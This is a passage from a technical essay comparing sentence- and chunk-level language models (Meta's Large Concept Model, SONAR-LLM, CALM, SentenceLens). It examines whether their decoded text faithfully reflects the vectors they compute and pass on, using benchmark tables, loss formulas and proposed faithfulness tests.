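| Two-tower diffusion | 0.233 | 0.231 | 1.137 | 0.938 |
| Quantised, predicting a vector | 0.236 | 0.237 | 0.610 | 0.847 |
| Quantised, predicting an entry | 0.240 | 0.246 | 0.682 | 0.704 |

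The regression model's predictions were the closest to the true next vectors, but this advantage disappeared after the round trip. Barrault and colleagues suggest that the model was predicting averages, which the decoder then moved to the nearest plausible sentence. An average can be fairly close to the right sentence and also close to many wrong ones, which fits another of their measures. The regression model's prediction was closer to the true next vector than to 72.4% of the other sentence vectors in the batch, compared with 80.6% for two-tower diffusion.

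The size of the gap is also about what averaging would produce. If x and x′ are two independent draws from a distribution with mean m, then

E‖x − x′‖² = 2 · E‖x − m‖²

A model that sampled fairly from the true distribution would therefore have twice the squared error of one that predicted the mean, so its typical distance would be about 1.41 times as large. The two-tower diffusion model's distance was 1.32 times that of the regression model on ROC-stories, and between 1.29 and 1.34 times on the other three collections. The comparison is rough, because guidance distorts the sampling and the published figures average distances instead of their squares. But it suggests that the diffusion model's distance is larger mostly because it chooses one sentence instead of predicting the mean.

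The second distance in the table compares the re-encoded sentence with the truth, whereas the round-trip measure ‖E(D(x̂)) − x̂‖ compares it with the prediction. The table still gives a lower limit on the round-trip measure, because by the triangle inequality the regression model's vectors must have moved by at least 0.237 − 0.177 = 0.060 on average. For two-tower diffusion the limit is only 0.002, but the vectors could have moved much further, since a vector can move a long way and end up equally far from the truth. The figures are therefore good evidence that decoding changes the regression model's vectors, but much weaker evidence that it leaves the diffusion model's vectors alone.

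The problem can persist when diffusion replaces regression. Barrault and colleagues trained two-tower diffusion models with several noise schedules, which determine how much training takes place at each noise level. With the schedule that spread training most evenly, decoding and re-encoding the predicted vector reduced its distance from the true one on C4 web text from 0.307 to 0.265. The round trip thus removed something that didn't belong to the true sentence. The system doesn't re-encode during normal generation, so the next step would receive the vector with this extra part still in it.

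Mutual information is a better indicator of whether the text makes sense to a reader. If the logarithms are natural, the two-tower model's score of 1.137 means that the context made each token of its sentence about three times as likely on average. For the regression model, the increase was only about 6%. On C4 and Project Gutenberg books, the regression model's score was negative, meaning that GPT-2 assigned its sentences a slightly lower probability with the context than without it.

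A sentence can also score well by repeating what came before. The two-tower model's predictions were about twice as similar to the closest preceding sentence as the true continuations were. Stronger guidance raised both mutual information and this similarity, but moved predictions further from the true next sentence. Some of the diffusion models' high scores may therefore come from paraphrasing the context.

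The measurements on individual sentences can't show whether the readout is faithful, because the model never used the decoded vectors. After each prediction, the researchers discarded the vector and supplied the true next sentence. The stories are more relevant because each version had to continue from its own output. The diffusion models came close to the 0.984 coherence score of an ordinary token model of similar size, so passing vectors on directly didn't ruin their stories. The regression model scored about half that. But a coherent story could still depend on parts of the vectors that its sentences don't express.

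A fairly direct test would generate a story twice from the same random noise, passing on x̂ in one run and E(D(x̂)) in the other. If the two stories had the same meaning, the text would contain nearly everything the model used. Barrault and colleagues don't report such a test, but their released code includes recipes for training the 1.6-billion-parameter regression and two-tower models. Other researchers could therefore run the test if they have enough compute for the training, which used 32 GPUs in the original runs.

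### Which intermediate states the decoder can read

SONAR's decoder can be applied to more than the finished sentence vectors, but what its output would mean depends on the state.

| State | Is it in SONAR's space? | Closest published readout |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted sentence vector | Approximately | All of the model's output |
| Plan vector (planning variant) | Approximately | The same decoder applies |
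| Partly denoised vector | Same coordinates, with noise | Noisy vectors of real sentences |
| Partial sum of codebook entries | Same coordinates, less precise | Partial sums for real sentences |
| Contextualiser activations | No | None |

Partly denoised vectors are the most tempting to decode because they might show how the model settles on a sentence, but the decoded text could mislead. Halfway through generation, the model may not have settled on a sentence yet. The noise-trained decoder would probably still write a clean one, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the model had already settled on it. Barrault and colleagues decoded noisy vectors when they measured fragility, but each of those came from a real sentence, so there was a correct sentence to recover.

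It would probably be better to decode the denoiser's estimate of the clean vector, which it produces at every step. In the two-sentence example, this estimate moves from the midpoint to one of the two sentences. Decoding the estimates in order could show roughly when they settle on one sentence, though the early ones would be averages and have the same problem as the regression model's output. A researcher could also run the model from many random starting points and decode only the finished vectors, which would show the alternatives more reliably.

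The quantised versions have a similar sequence of intermediate states. For vectors of real sentences, BLEU rose steadily as the researchers added codebook entries. They also fine-tuned a decoder partly on sums that stopped after about two thirds of the codebooks, so it should be able to decode the later partial sums. Early sums would probably give little more than the sentence's general subject.

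The contextualiser's activations are likely to be more informative, since the denoiser gets all its information about the earlier sentences from them. However, SONAR's decoder cannot turn these activations or the denoiser's hidden layers into text, because they lie outside SONAR's embedding space. A researcher who trained a mapping from these activations to sentence vectors would still have to check that the resulting text reflected information in the activations and not just patterns the mapping had learned in training.

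Barrault and colleagues don't decode the model's own partly denoised vectors or its contextualiser activations. I found no published attempt by others, though one may well exist.

### Plan vectors

One variant of the model predicts a short plan before it writes. Barrault and colleagues first considered a separate planning model, but tested a simpler design in which one network predicts sentences, paragraph breaks and plans. After a sentence vector that marks a paragraph break, the network predicts a plan vector, then writes the next paragraph with that vector in its context.

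To create training data, the researchers split documents into about 320 million paragraphs and had Llama 3.1 8B describe the topic of each in at most one sentence. The instructions asked for specific descriptions, such as one that named both Superman and the old enemy challenging him and said what happened, rather than just "Superman". SONAR then encoded the descriptions. A plan vector is therefore a prediction of an ordinary short sentence, and the decoder should convert it to text about as well as any other prediction.

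The planning model's stories averaged 2.82 out of 5 for coherence, against 2.74 for those of a one-tower model without plans. The difference was statistically significant at the 99.9% level but small compared with the variation between stories (a standard deviation of 0.6 to 0.7). Llama 3.1 8B, which had written the plans, also scored the stories. It wasn't given the plans when scoring, but it may still give higher scores to text organised the way it would organise it. In an earlier check, its scores agreed moderately with those of human judges, with a Krippendorff's α of 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement.

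Plan vectors are the closest thing in this system to readable reasoning, because the model produces them before the text they describe. But the coherence scores don't show that the model follows them. Learning to predict plans and breaks could improve the structure of a model's text even if the model didn't use the plans while writing. A researcher could test this by replacing a plan about a storm with one about a wedding and checking whether the paragraph changed to match. Barrault and colleagues don't report such an experiment or a comparison with random plans.

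### Fluency at seven billion parameters

Barrault and colleagues then trained a two-tower model with seven billion parameters on 2.7 trillion tokens and fine-tuned it to follow instructions. They measured fluency with a classifier that estimates the probability that a sentence is linguistically acceptable.

| Task | Large Concept Model 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B | Human reference |
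|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising CNN/Daily Mail articles | 0.767 | 0.973 | 0.972 | 0.963 | 0.850 |
| Summarising XSum articles | 0.683 | 0.941 | 0.922 | 0.769 | 0.987 |
| Summarising long documents to 10% | 0.791 | 0.907 | 0.848 | 0.667 | – |
| Expanding CNN/Daily Mail summaries | 0.474 | 0.844 | 0.959 | 0.951 | – |
| Expanding XSum summaries | 0.603 | 0.898 | 0.939 | 0.116 | – |

The Large Concept Model scored lower for fluency than Llama and Mistral on all five tasks. Barrault and colleagues note that human summaries also scored below the token models, and suggest that fluency classifiers may favour text written by language models. That explanation is plausible for the CNN/Daily Mail summaries but doesn't fit the XSum results, where human summaries scored highest and the Large Concept Model lowest.

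On ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, the model scored 36.5 on CNN/Daily Mail and 23.7 on XSum, both higher than Llama's 35.0 and 20.4, so its low fluency doesn't mean that the summaries had the wrong content. But the fluency scores do suggest that the decoder won't turn every nearly valid vector into a well-formed sentence. Barrault and colleagues warn that small prediction errors can produce vectors that the decoder can't turn into a correct sentence, so a reader can treat an awkward sentence as a sign that something may be wrong with the vector.

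The source of a factual error is harder to identify. On XSum, another classifier, which scored whether everything in a summary was attributable to the article, gave the model 0.358 and Llama 0.687. The human summaries scored only 0.352, so the measure is a poor guide to accuracy on this dataset. Even a clear mistake in a decoded summary could come from the main network or from SONAR. Passing the human summaries through SONAR's encoder and decoder and scoring them again could help separate the two, but the paper doesn't include this comparison. When the model expanded summaries, the resulting texts differed from the original articles, which Barrault and colleagues attributed partly to the decoder's tendency to paraphrase.

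### Limitations stated by Meta's researchers

Several of the limitations that Barrault and colleagues list also make the model harder to read. For example, it gives no explicit probabilities for possible next sentences. With a token model, a reader can see which other tokens were likely and how close the choice was. The Large Concept Model produces one vector, and the decoded sentence doesn't show whether other sentences were nearly as likely. Sampling many vectors would help, but Barrault and colleagues say the model can't yet score several candidates and search for the best sequence.

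Meta's researchers also think that a sentence may be too large a unit. A sentence of more than 120 characters can reasonably contain several concepts, and most sentences in a large corpus occur only once, which makes them hard to predict. Actual sentences are separate points in SONAR's space, and most vectors between them don't correspond exactly to any text. The researchers believe this is one reason diffusion has more difficulty with text than with images or speech. Because vectors for links, references and numbers are fragile, they warn that facts in generated sentences containing these "may easily be compromised".

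As a remedy, they propose a vector space designed for predicting the next sentence, possibly with an encoder trained together with the main network. That might improve the text but make the vectors harder to interpret. A frozen encoder provides training targets that keep the predicted vectors in the coordinates the decoder was trained on. An encoder that changes during training could produce vectors that an existing decoder can't decode, as happened in one of the Omnilingual SONAR experiments. Developers could retrain the decoder too, but they would have to repeat the tests of what it preserves.

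### Vectors from images and video

In *Unified Vision–Language Modeling via Concept Space Alignment* (ICLR 2026), Qiu, Duquenne and Schwenk add images and video to the system. They trained a mapping, which they call V-SONAR, from the output of an existing vision encoder into SONAR's space. The decoder from Omnilingual SONAR can then write a caption for a video. The captions reached BLEU scores of 23.9 on the DREAM-1K video collection and 39.0 on PE-VIDEO, compared with 19.6 and 30.0 for the best earlier vision-language models they tested against.

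Qiu and colleagues also gave these vectors to the Large Concept Model, which had trained only on English text. The model could handle tasks involving one or several visual inputs without further training. They then fine-tuned a version called V-LCM on images, video and text, using the same diffusion objective as before. V-LCM matched leading vision-language models on captioning and question answering, and did significantly better in 61 of the 62 languages tested.

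The result without further training is modest evidence that the model uses the content of SONAR vectors in the way the decoder would suggest. The model had never received a vector from an image, yet its output reflected what the image contained. This evidence covers only vectors supplied from outside, not those the model predicts and passes to itself.

Images also make omissions more likely. A one-sentence caption may leave out many things that a video shows, and the vector that the model receives may still contain some of them. If the model answered a question about the colour of a car that the decoded caption didn't mention, a reader with only the caption couldn't tell whether the vector contained the colour or the model had guessed it. Replacing the image vector with the encoded caption and asking again would help to distinguish these two cases.

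## SONAR-LLM and CALM: two ways of tying vectors to their decoded text

Meta trained its Large Concept Model to predict vectors, so the wording of the decoded text did not affect the main network's loss. During generation, the next step probably receives the predicted vector, including any information the decoded sentence leaves out. SONAR-LLM instead computes its training loss on the decoder's words. CALM, which packs a few tokens into each vector, feeds the decoded tokens back into the network during generation. The code released with SONAR-LLM also feeds decoded text back.

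### Training through a frozen decoder

SONAR-LLM, which Dragunov and colleagues published in August 2025, keeps the frozen SONAR encoder and decoder from Meta's design but changes the loss. If x̂ is the predicted vector and y₁ … yₙ are the tokens of the true next sentence, training minimises

ℓ(x̂) = −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | y₁ … yᵢ₋₁, x̂)

added up over all the sentences in a document. Hwang and colleagues used the same formula to train a decoder. Here the decoder's weights stay fixed and the vector has to improve.

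Khamadeev and Dragunov (2025), in *Sentence-level text processing proved to be comparable to traditional LLMs*, explain that the decoder receives the preceding tokens of the correct sentence at each position, a technique called teacher forcing. This makes it possible to compute a gradient, because every probability in the formula changes smoothly with x̂. If the decoder wrote its own sentence during training, a small change in x̂ would either leave the chosen words as they were or switch one of them abruptly.

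The gradient then reaches the main network in two stages:

g = ∂ℓ/∂x̂ and ∂ℓ/∂θ = g · ∂x̂/∂θ

Backpropagation runs from the token probabilities down through the decoder's 24 layers to the vector. Each entry of the resulting gradient, g, shows how a small change in one of the vector's 1,024 numbers would change the loss. The chain rule converts these entries into updates for θ, the weights of the main network. Freezing the decoder only stops the optimiser from updating the decoder's weights.

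This loss penalizes errors in the vector according to how much they lower the probability of the correct text. Suppose the true sentence is "The train leaves at 9:40" and the decoder gives the correct minutes a probability of 1%. If the minutes form one token, that token adds 4.6 to the loss. The word "at" adds little, because it is likely after "The train leaves" whatever the vector contains. Squared error penalizes a displacement of a given length equally in every direction, whether it changes the decoded time or leaves the text the same.

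The loss also changes what the model should predict when several sentences could come next. Suppose two sentences are equally likely. A vector from which the decoder gives one sentence a probability of 98% and the other 1% has an average loss of ½(0.02 + 4.61) ≈ 2.3. A vector from which it gives each sentence 45% has a loss of 0.8, so training favours the second vector. The decoder can still write a coherent sentence from it, because once the opening words of one sentence are written, the rest of that sentence becomes likely. Regression also leads to a compromise vector, but one determined by distance to the vectors of the possible sentences, regardless of what the decoder would write from it.

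It isn't clear how well SONAR's decoder can express such a compromise. The decoder's training involved choosing between paraphrases of one sentence, but rarely between sentences about different events. This may be one reason SONAR-LLM still falls short of token models in some tests.

### Many vectors for one sentence

A low loss means that this decoder, given the predicted vector and the correct preceding words, assigns high probability to the right next words. That guarantee is useful to anyone who wants to read the vector. But the loss doesn't measure the distance between x̂ and E(y), the vector SONAR's encoder would produce for the true sentence, so the two could be far apart. In the example with two possible sentences, they probably should be far apart, because the encoder's vector for either sentence would make the other unlikely.

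The loss also doesn't prevent the vector from carrying information that has no effect on the decoder's output. If the decoder assigns every token the same probability for x̂ + r as for x̂, adding r doesn't change the loss. A vector can probably carry a lot of such information, since most of a SONAR vector's precision makes no difference to the decoder.

Experiments on other frozen networks show how loosely text can constrain a vector. In *Exploring the Hidden Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, Mezentsev and Oseledets adjusted two input vectors until an ordinary frozen language model produced a chosen text from them. The model could accurately output hundreds of tokens in a single pass. Different random starting points led to different pairs of vectors for the same text, and any two of these solutions could be connected by a smooth curve along which accuracy stayed perfect. SONAR-LLM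 is more constrained because one network has to produce all its vectors, rather than fitting each one separately. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a vector is an encoded sentence just because it decodes to one.

The round-trip distance ‖E(D(x̂)) − x̂‖ would show how far SONAR-LLM's predictions lie from encoded sentences. A researcher could also apply a topic classifier, trained on encoded sentences, to the same vectors. If the decoded text were about trains but the classifier labeled the vector as a recipe, the vector would be readable only through the decoder used in training.

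Unlike Meta's model, SONAR-LLM gives a probability for any possible next sentence. To find out whether the model nearly wrote "9:14" instead of "9:40", a researcher can compute ℓ(x̂) for both versions. The result depends on both the main network and the decoder, so a near tie could mean that the main network's output didn't clearly favor either time or that the decoder couldn't recover the minutes from it.

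### What SONAR-LLM passes on

The loss alone doesn't determine what the model receives at the next step. The generation code released with the smallest model (39 million parameters) runs each step as follows.

1. The main network processes the vectors of all sentences so far and produces a final hidden state.
2. The program makes four slightly different copies of this state by adding random noise, and a linear layer maps each copy to a 1,024-number SONAR vector.
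3. SONAR's decoder writes a sentence from each vector and reports how probable it finds that sentence.
4. SONAR's encoder turns each new sentence back into a vector, and the program appends this vector to the history. It discards the predicted vector.
5. The program keeps the four best histories, ranked by the decoder's scores, and repeats the process for each of them.

So the passed vector is E(D(x̂)), and any part of x̂ that the decoded sentence doesn't express is lost. The stopping rule also uses re-encoded text, ending generation when the newest sentences' vectors are almost identical to the vector for "End of sequence." The code is a standalone generator, and Dragunov and colleagues may have used a different script for their published comparisons.

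Re-encoding can make a readout faithful to the next step's input even when it misstates the prediction. If x̂ favours 9:40 but the decoder writes 9:14, the next step uses the 9:14 sentence, which the reader also sees. SONAR's encoder could still represent the time imprecisely in the vector it passes to the main network.

The last step ranks sentences by the decoder's confidence in them given the vector, which gives the decoder more influence over the text than if it decoded only one vector. Common sentences that are easy to decode may therefore rank above more specific ones, even if the main network could have led to either.

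A small change to this code would make it possible to compare passing on x̂ with passing on E(D(x̂)), a comparison that Barrault and colleagues don't report for Meta's model. If the stories became incoherent when the model received x̂, the most likely explanation would be that x̂ differs from the encoded sentences the network was trained on. Further tests would be needed to determine whether x̂ contained any useful information.

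### Stories and hidden numbers

Dragunov and colleagues trained SONAR-LLM, a diffusion concept model, a regression concept model and an ordinary token model on TinyStories, a collection of short stories in simple English. They then had GPT-4o rate the models' writing. At 900 million parameters, the token model scored 9.1 for grammar, SONAR-LLM 7.1, the diffusion model 3.9 and the regression model 2.1. SONAR-LLM also scored higher than both concept models on coherence, creativity and plot consistency.

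Since the sentence-level models share SONAR's decoder, the gap in grammar suggests that SONAR-LLM's vectors are much easier for that decoder to turn into proper sentences. I hesitate to attribute the whole gap to the training loss. If the comparison used the released generation procedure, SONAR-LLM started every step from a clean encoded sentence, whereas errors in a concept model's vectors could build up from one sentence to the next. Re-encoding the concept models' decoded sentences before each step would separate the two effects. The diffusion model's low score is surprising, because Meta's diffusion models wrote stories almost as coherent as a token model's. Diffusion depends on many settings, and a team training a rival's method may not find the best ones.

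SONAR-LLM did better on measures of overlap with reference text, where it matched the token model on TinyStories. After pre-training on a broader mixture of text, it also summarised news articles better than earlier sentence-level models. Khamadeev and Dragunov note that it consistently beat the concept models but didn't always beat token models.

Retrieval was harder. In these tests, from the RULER benchmark, the model must find a number or code in a long text and reproduce it exactly. SONAR-LLM succeeded in 21.6% of cases with the decoder frozen and in 41% when the decoder was trained too. Training the decoder also lowered the pre-training loss but did not measurably improve summarisation. Dragunov and colleagues conclude that adapting the decoder matters mainly where digits and symbols must be exact.

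The improvement helps locate the errors. The number can reach the main network only through SONAR's encoder, which stayed frozen, so barring lucky guesses, each correct answer shows that the encoder's vector contained the number. In about a fifth of cases, then, the vector contained the number but the version with the frozen decoder failed to reproduce it. The 59% of cases that still failed are harder to explain, since the number could have been lost in the encoder, the main network or the new decoder.

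If the decoder is unfrozen, the predicted vectors may move away from the coordinates that SONAR's original decoder can decode, as with an encoder that changes during training. Researchers would also have to measure again what the new decoder preserves.

### CALM: four tokens in a vector

*Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes CALM, a model from Tencent's WeChat AI and Tsinghua University that uses much smaller units. CALM cuts text into runs of four tokens and represents each run as a vector of 128 numbers. If every word were one token, "The train leaves at" would fill one vector and the departure time would go into the next. Shao and colleagues call SONAR's autoencoder computationally heavy and fragile, and their own has only 75 million parameters.

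Its decoder recovers more than 99.9% of the tokens correctly, and it can't do so by guessing each word from the ones before it. SONAR's decoder writes one token after another, but CALM's produces all four at once, with the loss

−Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | z)

where z is the vector. No earlier tokens stand behind the bar. The decoder also processes each vector separately from the rest of the document, so almost everything specific in the decoded text must come from the vector.

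Ten numbers per vector were enough to reconstruct real text with 99.9% accuracy, but Shao and colleagues found it practically impossible to train a language model on such vectors. The encoder packed the information so tightly that a slight error in a vector could make the decoder output four unrelated tokens. The researchers made the vectors more tolerant of such errors in several ways.

- The encoder outputs a mean μ and a spread σ for each number, and training draws the actual number at random from that range. A small penalty keeps these distributions close to a standard normal one, so the encoder can't escape the noise by making σ tiny or μ huge.
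- The penalty alone caused 71 of the 128 numbers to degenerate into pure noise. The team therefore set a floor of 0.5 under each number's penalty, which removes the reward for pushing it any lower.
- Training sets 15% of the vector's numbers to zero before decoding, which forces the encoder to store information redundantly. It also hides 15% of the input tokens, so the encoder has to infer them from the other tokens in the run.

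In the trained autoencoder, σ is about 0.3, and the decoder still gets more than 99.9% of tokens right from the noisy vectors. As with SONAR's noise-trained decoder, error-free text therefore doesn't show that the vector is free of noise.

To compare models that give no probabilities, Shao and colleagues use a score called BrierLM. It draws two samples from the model, adds a point for each one that matches the true text, and subtracts a point if the two match each other. The final score combines the results for runs of one to four tokens on a scale from 0 to 100. In a small test model, the full set of measures raised the score from 3.99 to 4.70. The model that scored 3.99 probably used an autoencoder with the usual 128 numbers, trained only to reconstruct, so extra room in the vector seems to be enough to prevent the worst brittleness. Reconstruction accuracy was again a poor guide to the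 language model's score. It stayed high for vectors of 32 to 256 numbers, while the score varied and was best at 128.

CALM avoids averaging without many rounds of noise removal. A small network called the generative head takes the main network's hidden state and some random noise, and produces a vector in a single pass. Training minimises

2 · E‖ẑ − z‖ − E‖ẑ − ẑ′‖

where z is the true vector and ẑ and ẑ′ are two independent samples from the head. Consider again two equally likely answers at (1,0) and (0,1). A model that always predicts the midpoint has a loss of 2 × 0.71 − 0 = 1.41. A model that picks each answer half the time has the same first term, but its samples differ from each other by 0.71 on average, so its loss is 0.71. When the team squared the distances in this formula, BrierLM dropped to zero. With squares, the loss depends only on the mean of the predictions, which is the same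 weakness that regression has.

### Feeding back vectors or tokens

The simplest design feeds each predicted vector directly into the next step. Shao and colleagues tested this design and two alternatives, training a 12-layer model for 50,000 steps in each case.

| Input to the next step | BrierLM | Score for runs of four tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The four decoded tokens | 4.70 | 1.25 |
| The vector | 3.25 | 0.73 |
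| Both, added together | 4.40 | 1.12 |

The CALM paper attributes the result to the vector's compactness, which makes it hard for the main network to unpack even though it contains all the information about its four tokens. CALM therefore decodes each vector, looks up the embeddings of the four tokens and combines them into one input with a small two-layer network.

The last row shows that tokens are easier to learn from than vectors. The experiment can't establish whether predicted vectors contain anything useful beyond their tokens, because the earlier vectors in training come from the encoder. The encoder processes each run of four tokens in isolation, so its vectors couldn't contain extra information from the model. Testing whether a model could learn to pass itself useful extra information would require training it on its own predictions.

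For a reader, the important consequence lies in the order of computation. Let cᵢ be the four tokens produced at step i. With D as the decoder, F as the main network and G as the generative head,

zᵢ = G(F(c₁ … cᵢ₋₁), noise) and cᵢ = D(zᵢ)

Every later step depends on zᵢ only through cᵢ, so if zᵢ and zᵢ + r decode to the same tokens, the model will continue in exactly the same way from either, given the same noise. Such an r can exist because the vector can carry more information than the tokens need. The Llama 3 vocabulary, which CALM uses, has about 128,000 entries, so identifying four tokens takes about 68 bits. If the vector's numbers have an overall spread of about 1, the vector can carry roughly 220 bits at a noise level of 0.3. The extra information is lost at every step because only the tokens are fed back.

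Testing the text's effect is also easier, because a researcher can replace the tokens instead of constructing a vector that may not resemble what the model would have produced. The test is still necessary, since a model can ignore text it receives. Its choice of words could also convey something that a human reader wouldn't notice. CALM shares these limits with written reasoning in ordinary token models.

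Decoding the vectors doesn't reveal the computation between one run of tokens and the next. In all but its smallest configuration, CALM uses 16 layers of the main network and four blocks of the generative head before the decoder produces the next four tokens. That is far fewer than the 525 layers in one step of Meta's two-tower model, and not much more than a token model of the same depth uses for one token. CALM's decoder can't decode the hidden states in between because it was trained only on the 128-number vectors.

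These hidden states also persist, since the main network can attend to its activations at earlier positions when it processes later ones. The main network computes everything from tokens, and the random noise enters only in the generative head, so the hidden states contain no information from outside the text. But they can contain conclusions that the text hasn't stated yet. The network might compute the arrival time as soon as it processes "9:40" and use it a hundred tokens later. SONAR-LLM's main network can do the same with re-encoded sentences.

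### What each remedy costs

Computing the loss on text and feeding text back solve different problems, and a model can use either without the other. A model trained like SONAR-LLM could still pass on its raw vectors, and the next step might then depend on parts of them that the decoded sentence omits. Meta's model could probably re-encode its decoded sentences without retraining, since its training contexts consisted of encoded sentences. Feeding text back is more useful to someone who mainly wants to know whether the model works from that text.

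Training SONAR-LLM takes a lot of computation because every predicted sentence requires a forward and backward pass through a 24-layer decoder. Generation is also computationally demanding with the released code, which by default decodes and re-encodes up to 16 candidate sentences for each one it keeps. The main network needs less computation because it processes a shorter sequence. With 15 tokens per sentence, it compares 225 times fewer pairs of positions. Dragunov and colleagues calculate that SONAR-LLM needs less computation than a token model beyond 4,096 tokens, though this is a theoretical count.

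CALM's feedback is cheap by comparison, because looking up four tokens costs almost nothing and loses none of the text. However, its steps are only four times fewer than a token model's. Shao and colleagues compared models of several sizes, including the cost of the autoencoder:

| Model | Parameters | Training computation (10²⁰ operations) | Computation per token generated (10⁸ operations) | BrierLM |
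|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small token model | 281 million | 6.6 | 4.4 | 6.05 |
| CALM-M | 371 million | 3.7 | 2.9 | 5.72 |
| Large token model | 849 million | 22.5 | 15.0 | 8.98 |
| CALM-XL | 1.82 billion | 19.5 | 9.4 | 8.53 |

CALM uses much less computation than a token model and scores slightly lower, but it needs more parameters. The saving comes entirely from grouping tokens. With one token per vector, CALM used more computation than a token model and performed worse. Its score was also lower with eight tokens per vector than with four.

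CALM also lacks explicit probabilities, which SONAR-LLM retains. A reader can find out what else the model might have written only by sampling repeatedly. Making the output less random also requires repeated sampling. To imitate a token model at a temperature of 0.5, a common setting for more predictable text, CALM needs about 200 samples from its generative head at each step. Standard reinforcement learning methods also rely on probabilities and would need changes to work with CALM.

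CALM's developers currently have no reason to give up readable feedback, because feeding back decoded text scored higher than feeding back vectors. That could change with a different autoencoder. Shao and colleagues suggest one that takes earlier vectors into account and arranges its vectors by meaning. Such vectors might be easier for the main network to use directly, and they could contain information beyond their own four tokens. If feeding them back then worked better than feeding back text, developers would have to choose between readability and performance.

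## SentenceLens: reading sentence-by-sentence reasoning in an adapted language model

Meta's Large Concept Model, SONAR-LLM and CALM mostly generate text for a user to read. Hwang and colleagues use sentence vectors for something closer to hidden reasoning. Their model works through a problem with one vector per step, and only the last vector has to be decoded into text, because it contains the answer. They also adapt an existing token model, GPT-2, to predict the vector of the next sentence. Their tool, SentenceLens, decodes the vectors between the question and the answer, along with hidden states from inside the network.

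### Semantic and contextual vectors

The system has an encoder, a decoder and a latent model that predicts the next vector. All three start as copies of a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on the task. Hwang and colleagues train the encoder and decoder in two ways, both with the usual token-prediction loss. The decoder learns either to reproduce a sentence from a semantic vector, which encodes that sentence alone, or to write the next step from a contextual vector, which encodes the question and the steps so far.

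One of the paper's arithmetic problems, from the GSM8K collection of school maths questions, is about a woman whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The worked solution has two steps, 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 and 9 × 2 = 18. A semantic vector of the first step has to contain 16, 3 and 4, or the decoder can't reliably write them back. A contextual vector taken at the same point has to make the decoder write 9 × 2 = 18. It can omit 16, 3 and 4 but must contain the price, which appears only in the question.

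This should help with reasoning, because training pushes a contextual vector to keep what the next step needs, wherever it first appeared in the problem. It also makes the vector correspond less closely to any one sentence. If several next steps would be reasonable, training favours a compromise between them, as with SONAR-LLM's predictions. This probably matters little in arithmetic, where the next step is often fixed, but an explanation of a commonsense answer can continue in many ways, and the decoder writes only one of them.

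The contextual loss also does not determine whether the encoder or the decoder does a calculation. The encoder could multiply 9 by 2 and put 18 in the vector, or it could pass on 9 and 2 and leave the multiplication to the decoder, which is a language model fine-tuned on such problems. The loss would be the same if the decoder multiplied correctly. Once the decoder has written "9 × 2 =", it can produce 18 from its own words, whatever the vector contains. A readout of "9 × 2 = 18" is therefore weak evidence that the vector held 18. Finding 18 in the vector with a probe that doesn't use the decoder would be better evidence.

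Hwang and colleagues tested the contextual vectors with and without a contrastive loss that aligns the latent model's input and output vectors. This alignment should matter most when the model uses its own predictions as input.

### Reasoning with and without text between the steps

The latent model can run with continuous or discretised inference. In continuous inference, the system appends each predicted vector to the input, which also includes the full question. In discretised inference, it decodes and re-encodes the vector before appending it.

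Continuous inference still relies on the decoder to determine when to stop. After each step, the decoder produces one token from the new vector. If that token is the marker that opens an answer, the model stops generating vectors and the decoder writes the answer. Hwang and colleagues also trained a small classifier to recognise answer vectors. It was right between 98% and 99.8% of the time and could replace the decoder for detecting when to stop.

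They used four tasks: logic puzzles with invented words and many irrelevant rules (ProsQA), multiple-choice commonsense questions (CommonsenseQA), GSM8K, and a planning task where the model must find the minimum number of moves to rearrange seven blocks. The table gives the accuracy of GPT-2 Small with each kind of vector. The last two columns give the average computation per question, in billions of operations, for written chain of thought and for contrastive contextual vectors under continuous inference.

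| Task | Semantic | Contextual, basic | Contextual, contrastive | Computation, written reasoning | Computation, vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 86.0% | 92.6% | 81.6% | 101.0 | 70.2 |
| Commonsense | 27.5% | 37.0% | 35.5% | 25.9 | 10.0 |
| Arithmetic | 29.6% | 37.4% | 38.3% | 21.5 | 12.7 |
| Planning | 30.8% | 70.5% | 80.8% | 58.7 | 28.6 |

Contextual vectors generally did better than semantic ones, and much better in planning. Hwang and colleagues report that their sentence-level models matched or exceeded written chain of thought on logic and commonsense, and fell slightly short in arithmetic and planning. Continuous inference used 30% to 62% less computation. Inference that went through text saved less, though in planning, where a solution takes about nine steps, it still used only 52.3 billion operations.

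These accuracies are probably a little high, because the researchers report the best test score among their saved checkpoints. They did the same for the baselines, so the comparison is more reliable than the absolute figures. They tested models with up to 775 million parameters and found the larger ones more sensitive to training settings, which could widen the gap with written reasoning.

A further experiment paired a GPT-2 Medium latent model with an encoder and decoder from GPT-2 Small. The combined system solved 42.2% of the arithmetic problems, compared with 47.7% for a GPT-2 Medium that wrote out its reasoning. So a decoder from one network can work with vectors from another, at least between two sizes of GPT-2 with a small trained mapping between them.

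Comparing the two ways of running the model bears directly on whether the text contains what the model uses. Discretised inference did better by 3.3 percentage points on commonsense and 0.7 on arithmetic, while continuous inference did better on logic and planning. With 611 commonsense test questions, each accuracy has a standard error of about two points, so I wouldn't read much into the commonsense or arithmetic gap. On those two tasks, passing on only the text did not measurably reduce accuracy.

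It did lower performance on logic and planning. Re-encoding may have introduced errors, or the vectors may have contained useful information that their sentences left out. The second explanation is plausible for the logic puzzles, since Hwang and colleagues note that models able to track several states at once do well on them. A vector could represent several lines of deduction while its decoded sentence stated only one. But the two models that Dilgren and Wiegreffe examined could almost always solve logic problems without their latent steps, so high accuracy on such puzzles doesn't show that the reasoning happened in the vectors.

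### What SentenceLens decodes

SentenceLens applies the sentence decoder to the latent model at every depth.

1. The latent model processes the question and the vectors of the steps so far. Each layer computes a hidden state at the last position, so GPT-2 Large has 36 such states per step.
2. SentenceLens takes the state from one layer and gives it directly to the decoder, in place of a sentence vector.
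3. The decoder writes a sentence, or sometimes two or three.
4. The tool does the same with the output of the last layer, which is the passed vector.

There is more reason to trust the readout of the passed vector than the others, because the system already relies on the decoder to write the answer from one such vector. The decoder wasn't trained on states from layer 9 or layer 21.

The intermediate states might still decode sensibly. All the layers have the same width, and each adds its result to the vector it received, so a middle state shares components with the final one. Hwang and colleagues hypothesize that intermediate states "may become naturally decodable" because the model treats reasoning as a continuous process.

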